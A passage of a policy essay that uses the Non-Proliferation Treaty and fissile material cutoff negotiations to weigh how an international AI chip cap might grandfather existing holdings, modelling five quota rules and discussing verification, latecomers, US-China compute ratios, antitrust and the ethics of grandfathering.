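Members without nuclear weapons received two main promises. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

Article V added a third promise. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so the nuclear-weapon states agreed to share any benefits cheaply, without charging for research and development. The technique never caught on, so other states gained nothing from the promise.

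Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is vague about what the nuclear-weapon states must do. It sets no deadline and no number of weapons to destroy. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion, but its advisory opinions are not binding.

India refused to sign the treaty. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. The treaty would have recognised China as a nuclear power while requiring India to stay without nuclear weapons. India objected that the treaty imposed binding duties and inspections on countries without nuclear weapons and asked little of those with them. Indian officials later called this nuclear apartheid. India exploded its own device in May 1974, more than seven years after the cutoff for recognition as a nuclear power.

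### The indefinite extension of 1995

The NPT originally had a 25-year term, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. This gave the countries without weapons some leverage, since they were by far the majority. In May 1995 the members agreed to extend it indefinitely.

In return, the nuclear-weapon states accepted a programme of disarmament, which one of the deal's main supporters called "permanence with accountability". The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, lists its three parts:

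| Promise in 1995 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 | Governments finished it on time, but it has never taken effect |
| Negotiate a ban on producing material for weapons | Talks lasted a couple of weeks in August 1998 |
| Make progress in reducing nuclear arsenals | The United States and Russia made deep cuts, but the last treaty limiting them expired in February 2026 |

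The nuclear-weapon states' record is easiest to defend on the third promise. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now. But the steepest cuts followed the end of the Cold War and began before the 1995 extension deal, which probably had little to do with them. Once relations between Washington and Moscow soured, the other members could not make the cuts continue. They had given up their power to let the treaty lapse, though any of them can still leave on three months' notice.

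### The review conference of 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022.

The immediate cause of the 2026 conference's failure was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The previous two conferences also failed over regional disputes, in 2015 about the Middle East and in 2022 about a Russian-occupied power plant in Ukraine. The three consecutive failures are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that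 the treaty's bargain has broken down.

The changes to the draft are better evidence. An early version repeated the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The final draft left out that principle, along with calls for a successor to New START and a halt to producing material for weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five recognised states had pressed to remove language asking them to start disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently.

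*A Broken Bargain*, an essay from the British security think tank BASIC, argues that governments now treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate obligations, although states agreed to each in exchange for the other. American officials answer that a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense because China is building up its arsenal. That is a fair objection to renewing New START unchanged, but it doesn't explain why all five recognised nuclear-weapon states wanted weaker language about talks among themselves.

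### Few new nuclear powers, and no way in

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear threats, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear powers.

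The treaty surely deserves some of the credit, because its inspections made secret programmes riskier and its membership gave governments a reason to expect restraint from their neighbours. It is hard to say how much, because nuclear weapons are also expensive, and countries such as West Germany and Japan had American protection. Of the four newcomers, only North Korea joined the treaty, and it announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb.

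India, Pakistan and Israel cannot join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear-weapon states because the cutoff date in Article IX(3) excludes them. Changing the date would require a majority of the 191 members, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board. Otherwise, the three countries could join only by giving up their weapons first, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. The treaty therefore places no duties on three nuclear-armed countries, including any duty to accept inspections or negotiate.

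In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, waived its restrictions on civilian nuclear trade with India but kept them for Pakistan. The waiver gave India some of the benefits of recognition without the status. Pakistan resented the unequal treatment and has since raised it in another negotiation.

### The treaty to stop making bomb material

Fissile material, meaning plutonium and highly enriched uranium, is the essential ingredient of a nuclear weapon. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban its production for weapons. More than thirty years later, governments still disagree about whether the treaty should also cover the material they already have.

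Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, had to find terms on which the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva could start negotiating, and he proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty "banning the production of fissile material" for weapons. *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) records that some delegations took this to mean only future production, others thought it included past production, and others also wanted to discuss how states managed their material. All agreed that the mandate would not stop them from raising any of these subjects.

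All sides accepted the mandate because it was ambiguous, but this postponed the main disagreement. The conference decides by consensus, so one country can stop negotiations from starting. In 2009 it adopted a plan to negotiate on Shannon's terms, but Pakistan then blocked the talks. In 2010 Pakistan said it could not accept a treaty that would "freeze existing asymmetries" with its neighbour, according to a UN summary of the meeting.

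Pakistan makes its case most fully in Pakistan's *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015). It argues that the keenest supporters of a production ban have far more material than they need and have already stopped making more, so the ban would cost them nothing. Podvig's estimates for 2023 support much of this:

| Country | Highly enriched uranium available for weapons (tonnes) | Plutonium available for weapons (tonnes) |
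|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 |
| France | 25 | 6 |
| Britain | 22 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 | 2.9 |
| Pakistan | 5 | 0.5 |
| India | 0 | 0.7 |
| North Korea | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Russia and the United States have 94% of the uranium and about 90% of the plutonium. All five recognised states had stopped producing material for weapons by the early 1990s, though China has never formally promised not to resume.

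Pakistan's complaint about India is harder to judge, because it depends on which material is counted. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. On that basis Pakistan has material for about 250 bombs and India for about 90. But India also has more than 9 tonnes of plutonium from power reactors, which Podvig leaves out because countries are unlikely to use it directly in weapons. If it were counted, India would have enough for about 1,250 bombs. India could also use this plutonium to fuel a breeder reactor, which could produce weapons-grade material.

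Pakistan has a less principled reason to object as well. A ban would stop its four production reactors, which can add as much as 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, about 8% of its stock. But in 2005 South Africa also wanted the treaty to cover stocks, according to another UN meeting summary.

Pakistan proposes leaving the fissile material inside warheads alone and seeking "mutual and balanced" cuts in what states have set aside for new ones. Inspectors would monitor civilian stocks and material from retired warheads. A chip treaty could make a similar division, exempting chips that are running and cutting the stockpiles in warehouses.

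### The argument for banning production alone

The United States took the opposite view in its *White Paper on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2006), which said that a ban on future production would be hard enough to negotiate by itself. The US draft treaty left existing stocks untouched. It also had no international inspections, because the United States doubted that any system could detect cheating with high confidence. The ban would have lasted 15 years and could have taken effect with only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states as parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banning Fissile Material Production for Nuclear Weapons* (2006).

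Supporters of a production ban also argue that it would stop arsenals from growing and extend controls to countries outside the NPT. Governments could reduce their stocks through separate agreements, which has worked before. After the Cold War, Russia converted about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons into reactor fuel under a deal with the United States. A later agreement for each country to eliminate 34 tonnes of plutonium went badly, and Russia suspended it in 2016.

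Critics reply that if a treaty leaves out stocks, countries without weapons will lose their leverage over disarmament once they sign. They cite the NPT as the precedent, and the 2026 conference strengthens their argument.

Ignoring stocks also makes a production ban harder to check. If inspectors find undeclared plutonium, they need to know whether it predates the ban, and they cannot always determine its age, as New Paradigms Forum's *The United States and the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* points out. Serial numbers would make chips easier to date.

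Podvig thinks the two sides could compromise on a treaty that bans only future production but includes a firm commitment to eliminate existing material, with procedures for destroying whatever states later give up. He would also have states declare their stocks as a baseline for later cuts. He is much more doubtful about a formula for how much each state must destroy, because it would require secret details of every arsenal.

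This looks like the most promising version, but Pakistan has not moved towards it. In 2025 Pakistan told the UN that a treaty covering only future production was a "non-starter" and that Shannon's mandate had "outlived its utility". Pakistan took over the conference's rotating presidency in August 2026, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

### Why chips are a worse fit

Most countries could accept the NPT's two classes because they gave up little by renouncing nuclear weapons. Few had a weapons programme in 1968, and nuclear weapons earn no money. Each country was also safer if its neighbours did not acquire them.

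Chips have enormous commercial value. Swedish companies lost no customers when Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme, but a country barred from building large data centres would have to buy computing from countries that were not. Recognised status would protect the cloud companies of Parties A and B from foreign competition, which would give their governments a strong commercial reason never to recognise another holder.

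The NPT softened its unequal treatment of states without nuclear weapons by promising them, in Article IV, access to civilian nuclear technology, which inspectors could try to keep separate from weapons. That separation sometimes failed, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Owners can switch chips between permitted and prohibited work within hours, so a similar promise in a chip treaty would have to offer access to computing under inspection. Latecomers may regard renting from a rival as a poor substitute for owning chips.

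The United States and China host about 82% of the computing capacity added since 2022, so recognising only those two as holders would cover most of the world's chips. But the remaining 18% is spread across many other countries, some of which have spent billions of dollars on it. In 1968 most governments only had to promise not to build a weapon they didn't have, whereas under a strict chip version of the NPT, dozens might have to switch off working data centres.

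A threshold would spare smaller holders, but the recognised holders would still have no limit. At recent growth rates, A's 10 million H100-equivalents would become about 156 million in three years. The precedent is a basic mismatch, because the NPT aimed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, while a cap on chips aims to limit the total. If the main danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, which the largest holders are best placed to build, a treaty that only recognised those holders would not reduce it.

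Chips also wear out much faster than bomb material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a country that had a stock in 1967 could still have most of it today. After five years, A would have scrapped all the chips that qualified it for recognition, and the main value of its status would be the right to keep buying more. That right would be hard to justify as protection for existing investments.

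Rapid replacement of chips makes the dispute over existing stocks easier to settle. Suppose a treaty left existing chips alone but let A and B each add the same number of new ones a year. A's lead of 8 million would shrink to 3.2 million after three years and disappear after five, as long as the old chips were retired on schedule. Pakistan could not get a similar benefit from a treaty that ended plutonium production.

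## The same holdings under five rules

Recognising Parties A and B as permitted holders would let both keep growing. Rules that limit quantities lead to very different totals, even from the same starting point. After five years, Party A could have as little as 1 million H100-equivalents or as many as 30 million, depending on which of these five rules the negotiators chose:

1. A freeze by performance keeps each party at its original computing capacity and lets it replace retired chips.
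2. A freeze by chip count lets each party replace every retired chip with one new chip, however powerful.
3. An exemption leaves existing chips outside the cap but doesn't let owners replace them. Each party also gets an allowance for 1 million H100-equivalents of new chips.
4. A phase-down lowers A's limit by 1.6 million a year until it reaches a common ceiling of 2 million. B and C may hold up to 2 million from the start.
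5. A discount gives each party a cap of 5 million and counts the chips it held on the cutoff date at half their capacity.

### The assumptions

- On the cutoff date A has 10 million H100s, B has 2 million and C has 100,000. All of them are running, and the parties declare them all.
- Each party loses 20% of its original chips a year, so none are left after five years.
- Each new chip does three times the work of an H100. This affects only the freeze by chip count, because the other rules limit capacity.
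- Parties buy as much as the rule allows as soon as it allows it. When those newer chips wear out, they replace them with equal capacity.
- Nobody cheats or trades allowances.

The 20% rate is a round figure. Epoch AI found that developers used five recent chip designs to train the largest models for a median of 3.9 years after release. Chips can do other work after that, so five years seems a reasonable working life. Estimates vary widely. An unnamed Google engineer quoted in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), estimated that heavily used chips last three years at most. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say Google still runs some chips that are at least seven years old.

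Tripling the computing power of each chip is realistic too. Epoch AI estimates that the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as an H100, according to Princeton CITP.

### Five years under each rule

The table shows the most that A, B and C could hold, in that order, in millions of H100-equivalents. They start with 12.1 million between them.

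| Rule | At the start | After three years | After five years | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze by performance | 10 / 2 / 0.1 | 10 / 2 / 0.1 | 10 / 2 / 0.1 | 12.1 |
| Freeze by chip count | 10 / 2 / 0.1 | 22 / 4.4 / 0.22 | 30 / 6 / 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Exemption plus 1 million new | 11 / 3 / 1.1 | 5 / 1.8 / 1.04 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 3 |
| Phase-down to 2 million | 10 / 2 / 2 | 5.2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 6 |
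| Old chips at half, cap of 5 million | 10 / 6 / 5.05 | 7 / 5.4 / 5.02 | 5 / 5 / 5 | 15 |

After *n* years, A has 10 − 2*n* million of its original chips left. Its total under the three rules that need some arithmetic is

freeze by chip count: (10 − 2*n*) + 3 × 2*n* = 10 + 4*n*  
exemption: (10 − 2*n*) + 1 = 11 − 2*n*  
discount: (10 − 2*n*) + *n* = 10 − *n*

The last line adds *n* because every 2 million old chips that A retires free up 1 million of its allowance.

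The discount is the most misleading of the five rules. A's 10 million old chips count as only 5 million, so A meets the 5 million cap on the first day without giving any up, even though the cap sounds as if it would halve A's holdings. B's 2 million old chips use up only 1 million of its allowance, so it can add 4 million new H100-equivalents. C can add 4.95 million. The permitted total therefore rises from 12.1 million to about 21 million. C probably wouldn't use its full allowance, since the new chips would cost almost $150 billion at $30,000 per H100-equivalent, and its existing chips cost about $3 billion.

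A and B would each have the most capacity under a freeze by chip count, which could make it the easiest rule for them to agree on, even though it triples total capacity.

B does worst under the exemption. It can expand to 3 million at first, but it ends with 1 million, half of what it has now.

The exemption also restricts computing less than its final total suggests. It ends with half the capacity of the phase-down (3 million H100-equivalents against 6 million), but it starts with more. Over the five years, the exemption allows about 45 million H100-years of computing and the phase-down allows 50 million, where one H100-year is an H100-equivalent running for a year. If negotiators care about how much AI developers can do during that period, the two rules are nearly equivalent.

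All five rules would depart sharply from the current trend. The world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At a slower 2.5-fold a year, the three parties' total would grow from 12.1 million to almost 1.2 billion in five years. It would pass 36.3 million, the final total under the freeze by chip count, after about 14 months. Shortages of electricity or money might well slow that growth, but even the loosest rule would probably still make a large difference.

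The figures also leave out software improvements. Analysts cited by Fortune say software can make Nvidia's A100 run two to three times as fast as when it was new. If the H100 improved as much from here, A's frozen 10 million could do the work that 20 to 30 million do today, and none of the five rules would prevent that.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows A's holdings after five years, in millions of H100-equivalents, when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

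| Rule | Original assumptions | 10% of chips retire each year | A buys 2 million more before the cutoff | A hides 5% of its chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze by performance | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Freeze by chip count | 30 | 20 | 36 | 29 |
| Exemption | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Phase-down | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Discount | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

**Slower retirement** affects the exemption most. A would have 6 million H100-equivalents after five years instead of 1 million, and B would have 2 million. The parties would reach equal holdings only after ten years.

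The phase-down still gets A to 2 million chips on time, but it costs A much more. A's limit falls by 1.6 million a year while only 1 million chips wear out, so the number of working chips it has to leave idle grows by 600,000 a year, reaching 3 million at the end. At September 2026 H100 rents, those chips could have brought in about $86 billion a year. A government losing that much income would be tempted to ask for a slower schedule.

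The 10% rate is close to the yearly fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, which the computing news site Tom's Hardware puts at about 9%.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that owners also retire chips that still work, for instance to free up power for better ones. A freeze by chip count would lead them to do this sooner, because each replacement triples the capacity they get from one unit of allowance. If A could buy 10 million new chips in the first year, its capacity would reach 30 million that year instead of in the fifth. Under an exemption without replacement, A would run its chips until they broke, because it would lose capacity with every chip it retired.

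Using the same 20% rate for every rule therefore overstates how well the exemption and the freeze by chip count would limit A's stock. Under the exemption, the stock would probably shrink more slowly than the first table suggests, and under the freeze it would grow faster.

**A surge before the cutoff** matters most under the two freezes. It raises both A's baseline and the total A may hold afterwards by 20%, which adds 2 million under a freeze by performance and 6 million under a freeze by chip count. A surge this size is feasible for a rich party, since it equals the capacity Broadcom alone shipped in three months.

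A freeze by chip count also makes the surge much cheaper. Two million H100s would cost $60 billion, but 2 million old A100s would raise A's count just as much. If A could find that many at April 2026 used prices, it would pay $6 billion to $9 billion. It could later replace them with new chips totaling 6 million H100-equivalents.

Under the exemption or the phase-down, the surge does not affect A's holdings after five years, but A has an average of 1 million more H100-equivalents to use over the period. Under the discount, A gains nothing, because its 12 million old chips would count as 6 million and it would have to get rid of 2 million of them to meet the cap. B could still gain, because it has room under the cap. If B bought the 2 million chips instead of A, they would use only 1 million of its allowance, and it could start with 7 million H100-equivalents rather than 6 million.

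**Undeclared chips** do the most damage under the exemption. Suppose A declares 9.5 million chips, hides another 500,000 and secretly replaces the hidden ones as they wear out. Under a freeze by performance, its total stays at 10 million because it loses as much allowance as it hides. Under the exemption, it ends with 1.5 million while everyone else has 1 million, and the hidden share of its stock rises from 5% to a third. If A can't secretly replace the hidden chips, they wear out within five years, so inspectors should watch new chips at least as closely as they search for old ones.

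A's hidden chips would be harder to find if they were spread across many small sites. Five sites with 100,000 chips each would be easy to spot from satellite images and power use. A could use 500 sites with 1,000 chips each. For sites of that size, Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors and don't expect power monitoring to help. Inspectors would have to rely on suppliers' records, visits and informers. Each small site could still reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

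Real declarations might leave out far more than 5%. If China declared everything except its smuggled chips, it would leave out more than a third of its stock, according to Epoch AI's central estimates.

### What each rule asks of declarations and inspectors

The MIRI draft contains many of the tools these rules would need. Inspectors could work out a party's capacity from its register. When inspectors can't be sure how owners are using their chips, the draft requires the owners to switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices confirm that the chips stay off. A phase-down would need the same check if chips outlasted the schedule.

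Scher and colleagues would also let the United States and China, as the coalition's governing council, limit yearly chip production to what is needed to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. At recent growth rates, replacing 20% of the stock would take only about a third of the last year's output. Chip factories would therefore have a lot of spare capacity under a freeze by performance, which a party could use to break out of the treaty, so inspectors would have to watch the factories as well as the data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits at the factories, plus records that track each chip along the supply chain.

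Rules that treat old chips differently from new ones need a detailed list of existing chips early, which may be hard to get. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by day 10. Finding clusters above 100 would take until day 100, and finding the smallest ones, down to 16, would take about two years. By then two fifths of the original chips would be out of service. Inspectors would probably have to use packaging plants' records to work out which chips in small clusters were old.

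| Rule | What the declaration must establish | What inspectors must check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze by performance | Each party's total capacity, which requires the model and number of its chips | That owners retire old capacity before they add new, and how powerful each new chip is |
| Freeze by chip count | The number of chips, under an agreed definition of an AI chip | That each new chip replaces an old one |
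| Exemption | Which individual chips are exempt, by serial number | That no new chip passes for an old one, and that nobody has hidden chips |
| Phase-down | A's starting total, and that B and C are below the ceiling | Each party's total at every step, and that chips A has switched off stay off |
| Discount | Which chips are old, by serial number and date of packaging | That every discounted chip was on the party's original list, and that the party's counted total is within its cap |

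## Whether grandfathering locks out latecomers

Under a freeze by performance, Party A still has five times Party B's computing capacity after five years. Under the exemption or the phase-down, the two end up equal. A latecomer could reasonably fear that any treaty favouring existing holders would work like the freeze. The argument goes like this:

1. What a country or company can do with AI depends on how many chips it holds.
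2. Grandfathering keeps those holdings unequal.
3. Latecomers cannot make up the difference in other ways.
4. Grandfathering therefore keeps today's leaders in front.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them holds only under certain conditions.

### Testing the premises

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that a country may need enough chips in one place more than it needs a large national total. It projects 14.3 million AI processors for the United States and 4.6 million for China, yet concludes that China has enough to match the leading American training runs, which it puts at about 100,000 processors. Party C owns 100,000 H100-equivalents, so even C could attempt one run of that size, though it would have no chips left for experiments or customers. The largest runs have probably grown since the study.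 A large total still helps with other work, such as research, serving customers and running AI agents.

The second premise depends on replacement rights. If A may replace every chip, it keeps its lead for as long as the treaty lasts. Under the exemption it can't, but it still gets far more computing than B or C before holdings become equal. Over the five years, A would have about 30 million H100-years, against 10 million for B and just over 5 million for C.

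How much that head start matters depends on how AI develops. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper by the American research firm Rhodium Group, considers what happens if AI systems start to build their own successors. Rhodium sees the fundamental question as whether this would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. Equality in year five could come too late for B if the lead were decisive, but soon enough if the effect were gradual.

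Better algorithms help a latecomer reach a given level of capability, but they help less with catching up. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. B could then do with 2 million chips what A does today with 10 million after about a year and a half:

ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years

By then A would probably also have better algorithms, because ideas spread easily and a party with more chips can run more experiments to find new ones. A country can still get useful AI for its hospitals and businesses, but it may not be able to catch up with its rival.

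Latecomers can close more of the gap by renting chips, if someone will rent to them. Rhodium Group compares the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms. It expects the ratio to peak at 7 to 1 in 2027 if Washington lets those firms rent through American cloud companies. If Washington instead cracks down on renting and smuggling and withdraws export licences for Nvidia's H200, it expects the ratio to reach 12 to 1 that year. Assuming the same American total in both cases, the crackdown would cut Chinese firms' computing by about 40%. A latecomer that relies on rented chips may therefore depend on the country it is trying to catch.

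The entrenchment argument is strong against a freeze with unlimited replacement rights but much weaker against an exemption that lasts only as long as the original chip, unless the next few years permanently decide who leads.

### The ratio between the United States and China

American officials already treat the ratio of American to Chinese computing power as something they can manage. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the administration wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes a fixed lead instead. It puts the current ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggests aiming for 8 or 9 to 1, which would let American companies sell chips in China without giving it a large boost. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to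 stop sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

The gap between these targets is smaller than the uncertainty about the current ratio. With an American total of 10 million H100-equivalents, 10 to 1 means 1 million for China and 8 to 1 means 1.25 million. But a current ratio of 9 to 12 means that China could have anything from about 830,000 to 1.1 million, so it is unclear whether China is above or below Moolenaar's 10 to 1 limit. Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge this difficulty, noting that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. They also warn that a mistaken estimate would have lasting effects, because the chips it let through would run for years. A treaty with inspected declarations would at least give both governments a better estimate to negotiate over.

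The United States has also tried tying China's purchases to its own. A rule of 13 January 2026 lets companies apply to sell the H200 and some other chips to China, up to half the number sold in the United States for each model. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, works out the limit in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026):

2 million H200s sold × 85% in the United States × 50% = 850,000

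Counting sales of a similar AMD chip brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expects Chinese factories to make in 2026. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so these sales would nearly double the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures.

That one-off allowance is generous, but it would not let China keep pace with the United States. American buyers have mostly moved on to newer chips, so their H200 purchases have almost stopped growing, and so has China's limit, which is tied to them. CNAS points out that the American lead would widen if American computing kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed. A treaty that gave latecomers an allowance for particular chip models would go out of date in the same way.

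China didn't rush to accept the offer either. According to CNAS, Chinese customs authorities reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". CNAS thinks this is partly bargaining, but fear of dependence is also a reasonable explanation, since Washington can change the rule at any time.

A treaty would need China's consent. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will refuse any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

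Chinese reactions in 2026 fit their view of China. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry accused them of "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become a way to contain China. According to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American who brought up Cold War nuclear coordination in Beijing was told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." But Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think China's position may change if its companies start to see catastrophic risks in their own models.

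The case for threats is less convincing. The most obvious threat is to restrict China's access to foreign chips and rented computing, but it weakens as China makes more of its own chips. Under strict American controls, Rhodium Group expects a ratio of 17 to 1 in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grows fast. A country that signed under pressure would have a reason to leave once it could supply itself. Goldstein and Salib's claim depends on the word "permanently", and a treaty can set a date on which second place ends.

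### States with few chips

Most countries are closer to Party C than to Party B. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips many of them could buy. Its defenders replied that few countries would be affected, since most AI data centres were in the United States and allied countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* objects that this reply ignored Malaysia, which was on course to rank third in the world for data centres by 2026, and five other countries whose AI plans depended on getting more computing power: India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A freeze would also assume that countries with few chips now won't need many later.

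The remote-access rule of November 2026 removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but put new limits on five countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. If a treaty counted chips by location, Malaysia could have a large baseline while its own companies owned few of the chips.

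Climate talks give some idea of how countries with low baselines might respond. During the 2009 Copenhagen summit, someone leaked a Danish draft that would have cut rich countries' emissions by 80% by 2050. *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens 2011) recounts the outcry that followed when developing countries calculated that rich countries would still emit about twice as much per person as developing ones. The gap in chips is far wider. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China and a quarter of its population, so it has nearly 30 times as much per person.

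The summit still produced an accord in which most developing countries accepted some responsibility for cuts. Rich countries promised funding that would rise towards $100 billion a year by 2020, which presumably helped persuade them.

### Cloud companies, AI laboratories and new entrants

Companies that own chips would gain most from a cap with free allowances. At the hypothetical price of $15,000 a unit, the allowance for Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $75 billion.

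AI laboratories that rent their chips would do less well. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips, so if a cap made computing scarce, they would pay higher rents to the companies that own them. Long contracts might protect them for a while, and they could still outbid smaller customers, but some of the companies they rent from also build competing models. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, would be better placed because it owns most of its chips.

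New entrants would fare worst. A company that wanted 100,000 H100s would pay $3 billion for the chips and another $1.5 billion for allowances that established companies had received free. Established companies in theory gain no price advantage from this, since they could sell their allowances instead of using them, but the entrant still has to raise the extra money and find a seller. A cloud company with its own AI models may not want to sell to a rival at any price.

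Governments should therefore decide who gets the allowances. If companies divided them among themselves, they would risk breaking antitrust law. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The suit is about calls for a slowdown, not chip limits. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers would get less for their money.

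Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. A government cap would avoid their main complaint, though it could protect the same companies from competition. Public statements supporting a cap seem weak evidence of an illegal deal, and a private agreement on how many chips each company could own would be much stronger.

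### Whether past use earns a right

Philosophers have had this argument about greenhouse gases, where grandfathering means that a country's past emissions strengthen its claim to emit in future. Simon Caney wrote that "no moral and political philosopher (to my knowledge) defends grandfathering". Bovens quotes this line, then defends a limited version of grandfathering.

Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, defends another version, based on the burden of change. Suppose two equally rich countries, High and Low, emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must reduce their total to 10. Equal shares would require High to cut 5 tonnes and Low to cut nothing. Knight would give High 6 tonnes and Low 4, so that High still makes the bigger cut but a less painful one. He treats past emissions as only one reason among several and thinks a poor country's needs would nearly always outweigh them. By this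 argument, A might deserve somewhat more than an equally rich B but would have little claim against a poor C.

Knight's argument applies better to working chips than to their replacements, since A wants new chips for much the same reasons as B and C. A's businesses may have come to depend on cheap computing. That would justify a slower transition, but not a permanent advantage.

The philosopher Axel Gosseries objects that people have no claim to compensation if they should have known the old rules were obviously illegitimate. Knight replies that most people in high-emitting countries could not easily see the harm in their actions and shouldn't suffer for their governments' choices. That reply is less persuasive for chips, because a few well-advised companies own most of them, and some AI executives were warning about the dangers years ago. Still, owning chips before any limit exists isn't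 obviously wrong.

Bovens starts from John Locke's account of property. On this account, people who fence off and farm common land may keep it, even if some plots are bigger than others, as long as they waste nothing and leave "enough and as good" for everyone else. Bovens argues that early industrial emissions plausibly met these conditions until the atmosphere could no longer absorb them safely.

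The condition about waste would rule out claims based on chips sitting in warehouses. The United States would have more trouble meeting the other condition, because since 2022 it has used export controls to stop China from buying the best chips. China has fewer chips partly for that reason, so the American lead is a poor basis for a moral claim.

Equal shares aren't obviously fair either. Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, supports global equality in general but objects to applying it to emissions alone, because some people need more energy than others, for example to keep warm or run medical equipment. By the same reasoning, a fair chip treaty would consider what people get from AI as well as how many chips their country holds. A country with reliable access to rented computing might need few chips of its own, though its government would still worry about depending on someone else's.

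### Whether fewer holders are easier to monitor

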